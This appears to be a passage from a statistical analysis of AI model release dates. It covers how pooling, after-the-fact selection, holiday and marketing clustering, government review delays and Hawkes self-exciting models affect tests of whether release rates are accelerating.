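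A shared trend gives most weight to the companies that release most. On the ten-company list in Keenable's report, OpenAI has 63 of the 223 releases and Anthropic 27, so a change in how OpenAI divides its products could shift the shared trend. Refitting the model without each company in turn, as with Alibaba above, shows whether the trend depends on one of them. The standard errors also assume that companies set their pace independently. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* describes Google's switch to monthly releases as a way to match its competitors. If companies copy one another's pace, ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent companies would.

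Partial pooling is a compromise between one trend for everyone and a separate trend for each company. It assumes that the companies' true trends vary around a common average with some standard deviation τ, and it estimates each trend as

w × company's own estimate + (1 − w) × common average, with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where the estimates are logarithms of rate ratios and SE is the standard error of the company's own estimate. A company with few releases has a large SE, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average. If τ is 0.3, meaning that true ratios typically differ from the average by about a third, SwiftAlerts' counts give ratios of 1.7 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 1.6 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Meta (own calculation, with half a release added to each of Meta's counts to avoid a zero). The raw ratios ran from 0 to 2.5. The choice of τ matters, and five companies are too few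 to estimate it well, but even a τ twice as large would leave Anthropic and Google with almost the same ratio.

### Picking out the fast companies afterwards

Choosing a company to test because its release count rises most steeply on a chart causes the same false alarms and exaggerated estimates as choosing a split date after seeing the data. Suppose five companies each release models at random, at a constant average rate of four a year. The chance that a given company's count at least doubles from one year to the next is 22 per cent, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the five is 71 per cent (own calculation). Such jumps would be rarer if the companies released on regular schedules.

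The reply is that there was a theoretical reason to single out Anthropic and OpenAI before anyone saw the chart. If AI is helping to build its successors, the companies with the best AI should speed up most. SwiftAlerts presents its chart as a test of that prediction. If the prediction came before the data, there would be no need to correct for choosing among five companies.

Mollick (2026) wrote on 19 June that faster releases already appeared "to be happening at Anthropic & OpenAI", but not elsewhere. SwiftAlerts published its chart the next day, using releases up to that quarter. The general idea that self-improving companies should speed up is older than the chart and doesn't depend on it. But Mollick singled out these two companies after seeing their releases, so the same releases can't also confirm that choice.

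Releases after 19 June can test the prediction that Anthropic and OpenAI are accelerating while Google, Meta and DeepSeek are not. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic and OpenAI had ten releases from 1 January to 19 June, and the other three companies had six. From 20 June to 13 August, where the table ends, Anthropic and OpenAI had three and the others had six (own calculation). Anthropic and OpenAI kept roughly their earlier pace, while the others released about three times as often as before. Nine releases are too few to refute the prediction, and the p-value for this reversal is 0.16. A proper test would fix the two groups and the counting rule now and wait for about 225 releases, which would take more than six years at the five companies' 2025 rate in Epoch AI's table.

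## How do marketing calendars and rivals' timing bunch releases together?

Training and testing set the earliest date a company can release a model, but the company can wait a few days or weeks for a conference, a holiday or a quieter news week. Although these choices barely change how many models come out in a year, they make release dates cluster, which causes the ordinary tests for a change in rate to give too many false alarms.

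Outsiders rarely know why a company chose a particular release date, and much of the commentary is guesswork. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* reports that some people resorted to numerology to predict when OpenAI would release Astra.

### Rivals on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex "within minutes of each other", according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). The news site ForkLog reports that both companies had planned the same date and time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. If so, a list of release dates would not show the only reported reaction to a rival.

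Competing Super Bowl adverts are a plausible reason why both companies chose the same Thursday, though this is an inference from the dates. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* reports that the adverts were due to air that Sunday, and OpenAI's was for its Codex app.

When many companies release often, shared launch days are also common by chance. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had six launch days and Anthropic seven from January to August 2026. If both had picked weekdays at random, they would have had a 22 per cent chance of sharing at least one. Across all 13 developers, with 51 launch days between them, random timing would produce about seven pairs of rivals launching on the same day (own calculations).

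Launches a few days apart can also be a coincidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, one week after Anthropic's latest model (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). At the two companies' 2026 pace, about one in six OpenAI launches would fall within a week after an Anthropic launch even if neither company considered the other's timing (own calculation).

### Holidays and conferences

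The best candidate for a seasonal burst of releases is the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February in 2026. On 14 February, Baptista of Reuters listed nine products that seven Chinese companies had released since the 10th, including ByteDance's Doubao 2.0, Z.ai's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 followed on the 16th. Only five of the nine were language models, and the others included a video generator and a model for robots. Li, in *Billions in cash, trillions in tokens*, calls this the Chinese market's most concentrated launch cycle to date. Confirming that would require an equally careful search of ordinary weeks.

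At least two of the launches were planned for this period. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* had reported that Z.ai and MiniMax meant to update their main models within two weeks. The motive is less certain, but Baptista suggests that companies wanted to draw attention away from DeepSeek, whose V4 model seemed imminent, or at least to avoid being caught off guard as they were a year earlier.

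Marketing budgets are a more concrete explanation for the timing. Morgan Stanley estimates that the leading Chinese AI apps spent over $1.1 billion on holiday promotions, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Alibaba alone says it set aside more than $430 million. A company that pays to attract millions of users in one week has good reason to have its new model ready by then.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, go further by calling the holiday a Schelling point, a date on which companies converge without agreement because each expects the others to choose it. They also describe the bursts as periodic. They don't test either claim, and two holidays are too few to establish a cycle. Their wave also includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a Chinese holiday is unlikely to explain American companies' release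 dates.

Observers also disagreed about the previous year's burst. Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*, quotes analysts who saw it as a reply to Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure. But MiniMax-01, one of the models Lim lists, came out about a week before the Stargate announcement. One of the analysts also admitted it was hard to say whether the companies had timed their releases for the holiday.

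The evidence for a winter lull among American companies is weaker still. Thomas and colleagues' list of 20 models has a 49-day gap over the winter of 2025–26. A holiday break would explain it, but a constant-rate Poisson process with the same average gap would produce at least one gap that long about 55 per cent of the time (own calculation). The previous winter was busier on a list that includes Chinese companies. Borri and colleagues date DeepSeek-V3 to 27 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 to 20 January 2025.

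Developer conferences tie launches to dates that companies announce well ahead. Anthropic released Claude 4 at its first developer conference on 22 May 2025. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's I/O conference opened. The dates alone can't show that OpenAI was trying to upstage Google, though many people took it that way.

### Delays from government review

A government can also move a release date, as the companies involved said publicly in 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the directive behind the June export controls on Fable 5 covered only access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.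 The return was not a new release, and counting it as one would add an event caused by a political dispute.

GPT-5.6's limited initial release delayed its public launch by about two weeks. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 companies.

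Government reviews before release may now be routine. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before broader release. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

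A fixed delay affects the measured rate only when it begins. Suppose companies finish 60 models a year at an even pace, and a 30-day review starts to apply to all of them. About five releases slip into the next year, and five of that year's releases slip into the year after. The counts are 55 and then 60, a 9 per cent rise, although the companies' pace hasn't changed. Delays that vary can also create bursts if officials clear several models at once.

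Delays also differ between countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that, relative to the US, companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. A list of releases therefore needs to use one country's dates throughout.

### Why a company might wait, patch and then leap

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) offers a theory of why a single company alternates between quiet periods and bursts. In the model, the company privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, which fluctuates randomly. Outsiders see only noisy signals of that state, such as test results and release notes, and the company controls how often it publishes them.

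The company can change its state in two ways. A patch, such as a small adjustment to the model or its price, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to undo. Either one moves the state to a target level. Because both have a fixed cost, correcting every small drift would be wasteful, so the company waits until the state falls to a lower threshold, where it patches, or rises to an upper one, where it pivots. At each threshold,

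value of waiting = value at the target − cost of the change

The company could waste value by wavering between acting and waiting when it is close to a threshold. Buhai shows that, if pausing publication loses little enough value, the company does best to announce a short silence and then act. He calls the resulting pattern of two thresholds and two targets a release ladder.

The theory predicts that a company publishes less just before a major release and much more at the release. Patches should come quickly after that release but not before it. Debt shouldn't affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse, although it may affect pivots. In a list of release dates, the ladder would appear as a long gap, a large release and then several short gaps.

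Buhai describes how to test these predictions using monthly counts for each company, but he leaves the data collection and analysis to later work. Nobody appears to have published a test since. A run of patches after a big launch would be weak support, because new models have more faults to fix whatever the company's strategy. A lull in releases before the launch would be more distinctive evidence. Buhai's model includes only one company, so it can't explain why rivals launch together. He lists competition between companies as an extension.

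*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) instead considers whether to give defenders a model before potential attackers can use it, and for how long. It treats this as a game between the two sides and compares the predicted strategy with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. On this view, part of the delay before public access is a deliberate head start for defenders.

There is some evidence that adapted models get more likes when they are released quickly. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) examined 66,935 models that developers had adapted from 805 others on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Waiting 30 days longer after the original's release was associated with about 3 per cent fewer likes, and a doubling of rival models in the same week with about 5 per cent fewer (own calculation from the paper's estimates). The first effect encourages developers to release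 soon after the original, which bunches releases together, while the second encourages them to spread out. Liu and colleagues counted every model's likes on one day in February 2026, so later models had less time to collect them, which may explain part of the first effect.

### What bursts do to a test

Whatever causes the bursts, they reduce the number of independent events in a list. On the ten-company list, releases rose from 55 in 2024 to 84 in 2025. Treating the years as equally long, the test statistic is

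z = (84 − 55) / √(84 + 55) = 2.46

If releases always came in pairs, the 139 releases would reflect only about 70 separate events, and z should be smaller.

Let K be the number of releases in a burst, and let E stand for the average over bursts. If the bursts themselves follow a constant-rate Poisson process and their sizes are independent, the counts have

variance / mean = E[K²] / E[K]

To correct the test, the analyst divides z by the square root of this ratio. For pairs, the ratio is 4 / 2 = 2, so z falls from 2.46 to 1.74.

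| Size of bursts | Variance-to-mean ratio | Corrected z | p for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single releases | 1 | 2.46 | 0.007 |
| Half single, half pairs | 1.67 | 1.91 | 0.03 |
| All pairs | 2 | 1.74 | 0.04 |
| 90% single, 10% bursts of six | 3 | 1.42 | 0.08 |

*Own calculation.*

The second and fourth patterns both average 1.5 releases per burst, but the fourth weakens the evidence much more because squaring K gives large bursts extra weight. One big holiday wave a year can therefore weaken the evidence more than frequent pairs of releases.

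The correction assumes that burst sizes have the same distribution in both periods. If releases start to come in threes instead of pairs, the release rate rises by half even though the number of bursts stays the same. An analyst can check for this by tracking the number of bursts and their sizes separately.

### Estimating the ratio from monthly counts

Nobody knows the true distribution of K, but monthly counts are enough to estimate the ratio. The invented counts below have the same yearly totals as the ten-company list.

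| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 55 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 84 |

Each year's variance is the sum of the squared differences between the monthly counts and their mean, divided by 11. In year 1, the variance is 8.8 and the mean is 4.6, so the ratio of variance to mean is 1.92. In year 2, the ratio is 1.95. The two ratios average 1.94, and dividing the z of 2.46 by the square root of that average reduces it to 1.77.

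Calculating the ratio within each year keeps the rise between years from inflating it. Pooling all 24 months would give a ratio of 2.12.

A single year of monthly counts gives only a rough estimate. Even without bursts, the ratio from 12 months exceeds about 1.8 in one year out of 20 (own calculation). Monthly counts also understate bursts that last several months. Quarterly counts are safer for these, although there are fewer of them.

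### Correcting for the season

Some bunching is predictable, so analysts can remove it instead of treating it as noise. The simplest way is to compare the same months of each year, such as January to July. Comparing all of 2025 with January to July 2026 would mislead if autumn were usually busier than spring. Matching the months this way discards five months of every year. In the invented example, it leaves 33 and 49 releases, and z falls from 2.46 to 1.77 before any correction for bursts.

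The Lunar New Year fell on 29 January in 2025 and 17 February in 2026, so comparing only the two Januaries would include the run-up to the holiday in the first year but hardly any of it in the second. The period from January to July includes the run-up in both years.

Poisson regression can use the whole year if it includes a term for each calendar month alongside the company levels and the shared trend. In the invented data, February, May and November are busy in both years. Adding the month terms lowers the variance-to-mean ratio from 1.94 to 0.94, and z can stay at 2.46 (own calculation). Unpredictable bursts make a comparison between full years more uncertain, but a season that repeats every year does not.

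Month terms also leave less information for estimating the trend. They add 11 parameters, and the trend can then be estimated only by comparing each month with the same month in other years. With a single year of data, a trend can't be distinguished from seasonal effects. Separate terms for every month of every year would absorb the trend completely.

A simpler version has one term for the two weeks before the Lunar New Year, applied only to Chinese companies, and perhaps another for the winter holidays. As with split dates, the analyst has to choose these periods before looking at the counts.

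The last option is to merge all releases that fall within a few days of each other, whichever company made them. This needs no model of the season, but it discards the size of each burst. It also hides real acceleration, because more releases fall close together by chance as the rate rises. Suppose releases follow a Poisson process and any release within three days of the previous one is merged with it. Rates of 55 and 84 releases a year then become about 35 and 42 merged events, so a 53 per cent rise shrinks to 20 per cent. Above about 122 releases a year, the number of merged events falls as the release rate rises (own calculations).

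That reversal doesn't occur if each new three-day block starts with the first release after the previous block ends, but the 53 per cent rise still shrinks to 31 per cent. Merging is therefore safer for one company's list, where releases are sparse, than for the whole industry. After merging releases or adding calendar terms, the analyst has to estimate the variance-to-mean ratio again, because dividing z by the square root of the original ratio would correct for the same bursts twice.

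## Can a self-exciting model show that releases trigger more releases?

Bursts of releases could occur because one release leads to another, although correcting a test for bursts treats them as noise. A company might bring a launch forward because a rival has released a model, or build on weights that another developer has just published. If each release led to more than one further release on average, the pace would keep rising with no other cause.

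The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced a self-exciting model, now called the Hawkes process, in 1971. Fitting it to a list of release dates always produces an estimate of how much triggering there is, but that estimate can be high even when no release has triggered another.

### The rate after three releases

In a Hawkes process, the rate is a baseline plus a contribution from every past event, which fades over time. In the most common version, the contributions fade exponentially:

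λ(t) = μ + Σ (n / d) × e^(−(t − tᵢ) / d), summed over all releases before t

Here μ is the baseline rate and tᵢ is the date of release i. The memory time d is how long a release's contribution to the rate takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. In this model, n is the branching ratio, the average number of releases that one release directly triggers, not the number of releases on a list.

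Take the first three announcements of November 2026: Anthropic's on the 9th, Google's on the 10th and OpenAI's on the 17th. Suppose the baseline is 0.05 releases a day, n is 0.5 and the memory time is ten days, and ignore everything earlier. Each release then raises the rate by 0.5 / 10, or 0.05. Just before OpenAI's release, the contributions from the other two are eight and seven days old, and the rate is

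0.05 + 0.05 × e^(−0.8) + 0.05 × e^(−0.7) = 0.05 + 0.022 + 0.025 = 0.097

| Release | Rate just before | Rate just after |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 10 November | 0.095 | 0.145 |
| 17 November | 0.097 | 0.147 |

*Own calculation with invented parameters; rates are per day.*

If nothing else came out, the rate would be almost back to the baseline by 17 December, at 0.055.

The same process can be described as a set of family trees, as Laub and colleagues explain. Baseline releases arrive at a constant rate, like immigrants to a country. Every release then has a random number of children, averaging n, and the children have children of their own. When n is 0.5, a baseline release has on average half a child, a quarter of a grandchild and so on, which adds up to one descendant. The average family therefore has two members. In general it has 1 / (1 − n), so the long-run rate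 is

μ / (1 − n)

or 0.1 releases a day in this example. The share of all releases that earlier ones triggered is n, here one half.

The dates don't show which release triggered which, but the model gives a probability for each possible source, equal to that source's contribution divided by the total rate. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, when the rate in the example was 0.138. The probability that Neon was a baseline release is 0.05 / 0.138, or 36 per cent. The probability that OpenAI's release the day before triggered it is 33 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for Google's earlier release and 15 per cent for Anthropic's (own calculation). These figures depend only on the dates and the assumed parameters. A lab can't finish a frontier model in a day in response to a rival, so OpenAI's release could only have affected Neon's launch date.

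### Below, at and above one

When n is below 1, every family eventually dies out and the expected rate settles at its long-run value. When n equals 1, the expected rate rises linearly without limit, and above 1 it grows exponentially. The table shows the expected number of releases a month, using the same baseline and memory time and starting with no past releases.

| n | After 100 days | After a year | Long run |
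|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 17 | 56 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 30 | 620 | no limit |

*Own calculation; a month is 30 days.*

Laub and colleagues write that a process with n above 1 eventually explodes. Sornette (2026) makes this more precise in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, showing that the expected number of events in T days is at most μT × e^(nT / d), which is very large when T is long but always finite. A value of n above 1 can therefore describe a real list of events for a while, as it describes the early weeks of an epidemic.

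Once exponential growth is under way, the release rate grows by a fraction of about (n − 1) / d per day. If triggering caused all of the seven-company list's growth of about 82 per cent a year, n would be 1.05 with a memory time d of 30 days, 1.3 with six months and 1.6 with a year (own calculation). A growing baseline with no triggering could produce the same growth.

Triggering also makes counts more uneven. Over long periods, when n is below 1,

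variance / mean = 1 / (1 − n)²

so an ordinary test for a change in rate needs its z-score multiplied by 1 − n. The ten-company list's rise in 2025, with a z of 2.46, stops being significant if n is above 0.33 (own calculation).

Turning the formula round gives a quick estimate of n from counts alone:

n = 1 − 1 / √(variance / mean)

LM Market Cap's catalogue has a variance-to-mean ratio of about seven, which gives an n of 0.62. If triggering were the only cause of the uneven counts, earlier releases would have triggered 62 per cent of the catalogue.

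### Fitting the model

A fit that uses the exact dates maximises the log-likelihood, which is again the sum of ln λ(tᵢ) minus the expected number of events in the window. For a Hawkes process observed for T days, that expected number is

μT + n × Σ (1 − e^(−(T − tᵢ) / d))

The part in brackets is the expected share of each release's children that fall inside the window. A release on the last day has had no time to trigger anything, so a fit without this correction would underestimate n.

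*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) shows how to simplify the search. At the best fit, the expected number of events equals the observed number, so n and d determine μ. The analyst can try a range of memory times d, find the best n for each and keep the pair with the highest likelihood. The likelihood may have several peaks, so the search needs several starting points.

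Sornette uses a method that works more directly with the family trees. The analyst guesses the parameters, calculates the probability of every possible parent (as for Neon above), and re-estimates n as the expected number of children divided by the number of releases that could have had them. Repeating these steps until the values stop changing gives the same maximum.

The list also omits releases from before the window. Any releases they triggered inside the window look like baseline releases, so the fit overestimates μ and underestimates n.

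Fitting the model to the five announcements of November 2026 over the whole month gives a best estimate of zero for n with memory times of 1, 2, 5 and 10 days (own calculation). The announcements looked like a burst because two pairs were each a day apart, but two such pairs among five events are common enough under a constant rate that adding triggering doesn't improve the fit.

### A changing rate looks like triggering

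Filimonov and Sornette tested the method on simulated data in which no event triggered another. For each trading day from 1998 to 2012, they simulated a constant-rate Poisson process at that day's average rate of price changes in a US stock-index future. They joined the days into two-month stretches and fitted a Hawkes process with a constant baseline to each stretch. The true n was zero, but the estimate stayed close to 1 for almost the whole 14 years. It was still above 0.8 when they left out unusually short trading days.

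With a constant baseline, the fit attributes the whole difference between busy and quiet days to triggering, because nothing else in the model can account for it. The time-rescaling check didn't reveal this mistake because the rescaled gaps looked like those of a well-fitting model.

Mixing two periods with different amounts of triggering causes a similar error. Filimonov and Sornette joined a simulated series with an n of 0.5 to one with an n of 0.2, and the estimate of n for the combined series was 1.

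Daily activity in the real market varied by a factor of two to five within two months. The pace of AI releases changes more slowly but by a similar factor, rising 4.5-fold between 2023 and 2026 on the ten-company list. If releases within each year were completely random at that year's average rate, the variance formula would still give an n of about 0.31 from monthly counts and 0.52 from quarterly ones (own calculation). The quarterly figure is higher because random variation averages out over longer periods, while the difference between years doesn't.

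Seasonal patterns have the same effect. For the invented monthly counts with busy Februaries, Mays and Novembers, the formula gives an n of 0.28. This falls to zero once each calendar month has its own term.

The rate may also drift up and down without any trend or season. Jung and Lee (2026), in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, give a formula for the apparent branching ratio when there is no triggering:

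apparent n = 1 − 1 / √F, with F = 1 + 2 × (variance of the rate) × (persistence time) / (mean rate)

The persistence time measures how long a busy or quiet spell tends to last. If a list averages 50 releases a year, and its underlying rate typically strays 30 per cent from that average in spells of about three months, F is 1 + 2 × 15² × 0.25 / 50, or 3.25, and the apparent n is 0.45 (own calculation). A funding cycle or a chip shortage could easily cause that much drift.

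### Several companies and a shared signal

A single n can't show who reacts to whom. For several companies, analysts replace it with a matrix in which each entry is the average number of one company's releases that a single release by another directly triggers. Here is an invented example:

| | One release by A | One release by B |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers further releases by A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Triggers further releases by B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

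If each company has a baseline of four releases a year, their long-run rates satisfy

rate of A = 4 + 0.2 × rate of A + 0.1 × rate of B

rate of B = 4 + 0.4 × rate of A + 0.2 × rate of B

and the solution is six a year for A and eight for B. The two companies have the same baseline, but B releases more because it reacts more strongly to A than A does to B. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, here 0.4, takes the place of n, and the rates settle down only if it is below 1.

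The matrix grows quickly with the number of companies. Ten companies need 100 entries, ten baselines and at least one memory time, so the model would have at least 111 parameters to fit to the 223 releases on the ten-company list. Laub and colleagues describe a similar model of stock-market crashes that economists could fit only to pairs of markets, even after simplifying it.

The standard model also fits poorly within companies. Each company's releases come at fairly regular intervals, which suggests that a release lowers the company's release rate for a while. In the standard model, a release can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged, so the closest fit sets the company's influence on itself to zero. Some versions allow a release to lower the rate, but they are harder to analyse.

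Jung and Lee ask whether influence between two streams of events is real or only apparent. In their main example, both streams respond to the same outside signal, one immediately and the other after a fixed delay, but neither affects the other. The quick stream's events tend to come before the slow stream's, so past events in the quick stream help predict events in the slow one.

A Hawkes process, in which the streams trigger each other, can provably have exactly the same average rates and the same covariances at every time lag as streams that only respond to a shared signal. An analysis based only on averages and correlations therefore can't separate the two explanations, however long the record. The proof covers streams with equal rates and equal sensitivity to the signal, but one such case is enough to show that a good fit doesn't establish that the streams influence each other.

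For AI companies, the signal could be a published training method, a new generation of chips or a holiday. Suppose the signal persists for about 90 days and one company responds 30 days later than another. If the signal is weak, about 64 per cent of the apparent influence between them runs from the quick company to the slow one (own calculation from Jung and Lee's formula). The share rises as the signal gets stronger. A reader of the fitted matrix would conclude that the slow company follows the quick one.

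Jung and Lee show that patterns involving three events at a time contain extra information that can help tell the explanations apart, although in their simulations this method worked poorly when the signal was weak. Observing the signal directly is more practical. For example, an analyst who suspects that the Lunar New Year affects release dates can add it to the baseline and check whether the apparent influence among Chinese companies disappears.

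### A temporary episode of triggering

Triggering might also be strong for a few months and weak the rest of the time. Claims that releases have recently begun to trigger one another are about such an episode, which a model with a single constant n describes badly.

Sornette simulated lists in which n was 0.65, except for a period of eight memory times when it was 1.35. Fitting one constant n gave a median estimate of 0.96, although n averaged only 0.79 over the whole simulation. An analyst would have concluded that the process was always just short of runaway growth, when it had actually grown exponentially for a while before that growth ended.

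A better model lets n change at two unknown dates, but an outside surge could then look like an episode of triggering. Sornette therefore simulated surges in which the baseline rose fivefold and n stayed at 0.65. When only n could change, the search falsely detected an episode with n above 1 in 2.5 per cent of the simulated lists. Testing a change in the baseline as an alternative explanation cut false detections to 0.5 per cent, but it also reduced the share of real episodes detected from 78 to 71 per cent.

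These rates assume that the analyst knows the memory time. When Sornette allowed only n to change and set the memory time to twice its true value, the search wrongly classified 34 per cent of the surges as triggering. If the memory time is too long, the fit attributes events to much earlier, unrelated ones. Estimating the memory time from the data reduced false detections to 4 per cent, but the search then found only 65 per cent of the real episodes.

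Epidemiologists can measure the memory time separately by tracing who infected whom. Sornette used such a measurement for the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea. With n held constant, the estimate was 1.77, which suggested that the outbreak was growing throughout. The more flexible model showed that people who fell ill from 28 May onwards infected only about 0.05 others each, and 98 documented transmissions were broadly consistent with this model. For AI releases, the memory time could be days if companies react by bringing launches forward, or many months if they build on one another's work. Few reactions are documented, though ForkLog's report that Anthropic moved a launch 15 minutes earlier would count as one.

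Detecting an episode depends mainly on how many releases it contains, provided enough time has passed to see what they triggered. Sornette's simulated lists had medians of roughly 180 to 1,700 events. His formula gives the number needed inside the episode when its dates and the memory time are known:

| n during the episode | Releases for a 50% chance of detection | Releases for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
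| 1.05 | 2,100 | 4,900 |
| 1.2 | 150 | 350 |
| 1.35 | 56 | 130 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 70 |

*Own calculation from Sornette's formula.*

The ten-company list has 55 releases from January to July 2026. Even if n had been 1.35 for all seven months, a test would have had at most a 50% chance of detecting it.

### What a few dozen releases can show

A single company has even fewer releases to analyze. Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A new method for augmenting short time series*, simulated a Hawkes process with an n of 0.9 that produced six events. They then varied the size of each event's initial contribution widely while holding n at 0.9. The log-likelihood changed by only about 0.8, so six dates are far too few to distinguish a strong reaction that fades quickly from a weak one that lasts.

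In that example, the data constrained n better than the memory time, d. In lists with a growth episode, however, Sornette found that the data determined the growth rate, (n − 1) / d, but neither n nor d separately. In one simulated list with a memory time of 1, each event in the episode triggered 1.28 others on average. The fit gave an n of 1.71 and a memory time of about 2.6, yet its growth rate was almost exactly right. A fitted n from a short list is therefore hard to interpret without outside knowledge of how fast companies react.

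Utkarsh and colleagues also compared Hawkes and constant-rate models on simulated lists of 30 events. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a higher likelihood and penalises extra parameters. Single lists were generally inconclusive, and they got a clear answer only by pooling ten lists of the same kind. The comparison is also lopsided because a constant rate is a special case of the Hawkes model, which has three more parameters. The constant-rate model's AIC can therefore be better by at most 6 points, which is about the margin they required for 95 per cent confidence, so even a list generated at a constant rate can barely produce strong evidence against triggering.

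Pooling also has risks. The researchers applied their method to pain reports from 39 people with sickle cell disease. When each person's reports were analysed separately, 28 of the 39 lists favoured a constant rate, but after similar patients were pooled, 36 favoured a Hawkes process. The estimated memory times ran from 30 seconds to six minutes, which is short for a disease process and may partly reflect people entering several reports in one sitting.

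Release lists have a similar problem with same-day launches. A Hawkes process doesn't allow ties, so analysts often separate tied events by adding small random amounts to their dates. Filimonov and Sornette simulated what happens when those amounts are too small. They generated completely random events, about seven a second, and recorded their times only to the second. Spreading the events in each second over a single millisecond produced an n of about 0.86 instead of the correct value of zero.

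The equivalent mistake with releases would be to record two same-day launches as a few minutes apart. In Epoch AI's table for January to August 2025, at least nine of the 43 rows share a date with another model from the same company. If the fit treated them as near-simultaneous events, each would look like an immediate reaction, and n would be at least 9 / 43, or 0.21, just because companies launched models together (own calculation).

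Merging one developer's launches removes those ties. For rivals that launch on the same day, Filimonov and Sornette's advice implies spreading the launches over the full 24 hours. The analyst should repeat this many times with different random hours, as Sornette did for MERS cases with the same date, and check whether n changes. An estimated memory time of less than a day is a warning sign, because the dates don't record the time of day.

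Triggering that takes many months is hard to measure for another reason. Over a few years of data, a slow, spread-out reaction looks almost the same as a higher baseline. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proves a limit for models in which some of the triggering can be very slow. For any method, the worst-case error in n shrinks no faster than the length of the record raised to the power

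−γ / (2γ + 1)

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when reactions are slower. Halving an ordinary statistical error takes four times as much data. Here it takes more than eight times as much, and 16 times when γ is 0.5. The result strictly concerns very long records, but as a rough guide, a list that began in 2023 would have to run past 2050 to halve its present error. This is a serious limitation for AI, since building on another company's model usually takes months.

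### A Hawkes model of AI patents

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) fitted Hawkes models to a related and much larger data set, US patent documents published between 2014 and 2023. They divided AI patents into eight fields, such as machine learning, speech and hardware. They wanted to link the pace of patenting to public interest in AI, which they measured with Google searches.

They chose their models using data up to 2022 and kept 2023 for testing. The self-exciting Hawkes baseline scored −34.7 on a likelihood-based measure, where higher is better. Their model, which adds a connection from patents to public interest, scored −30.4, and its typical error in the monthly counts was 471 patents, compared with 532 for the baseline. With only 12 test months, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in score ran from −9 to 14, so the improvement could be due to chance. The added connection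 also doesn't explain the better score, because a version of their model without it scored −30.3.

These results don't show whether one patent triggers another. Rafe and Das compared their model with two Hawkes models, but not with a Poisson model of the counts with a constant or trending rate. AI patenting rose sharply after 2020, so a simple trend might have forecast 2023 just as well.

Rafe and Das also tested for sudden changes around four events in 2022: the releases of DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. For each month of that year, they checked whether separate models before and after it predicted better than a single model. The eight months without a chosen event served as a comparison. The split at February, one of those eight, performed best. DALL-E 2's month ranked second and ChatGPT's 11th out of 12, so they concluded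 that there was no robust break.

Using comparison months guarded well against choosing a date after seeing the data. But US patent applications normally become public about 18 months after filing, so most inventions that ChatGPT prompted would have appeared after the data ended in December 2023.

A self-exciting model fitted to AI releases would use dates closer to the events of interest, but it would have only hundreds of dates instead of millions, so comparing it with other models would matter even more.

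### A minimum procedure

The most useful way to compare models is to test them on dates not used to fit them. The released counts are enough to illustrate this for models without triggering. Suppose an analyst had fitted three simple models to 2023–2025 and used them to forecast 2026, up to 31 July for the ten-company list and 16 July for the seven-company list. Each model's score is the log-likelihood of the 2026 count under that model, relative to the constant-rate model.

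| Model | Ten companies: forecast | Score | Seven companies: forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate since 2023 | 31 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2025 rate continues | 49 | 7.2 | 13 | 5.3 |
| Log-linear trend | 83 | 2.2 | 18 | 7.9 |
| Actual releases | 55 | | 23 | |

*Own calculation from the counts that Keenable and Segreto report.*

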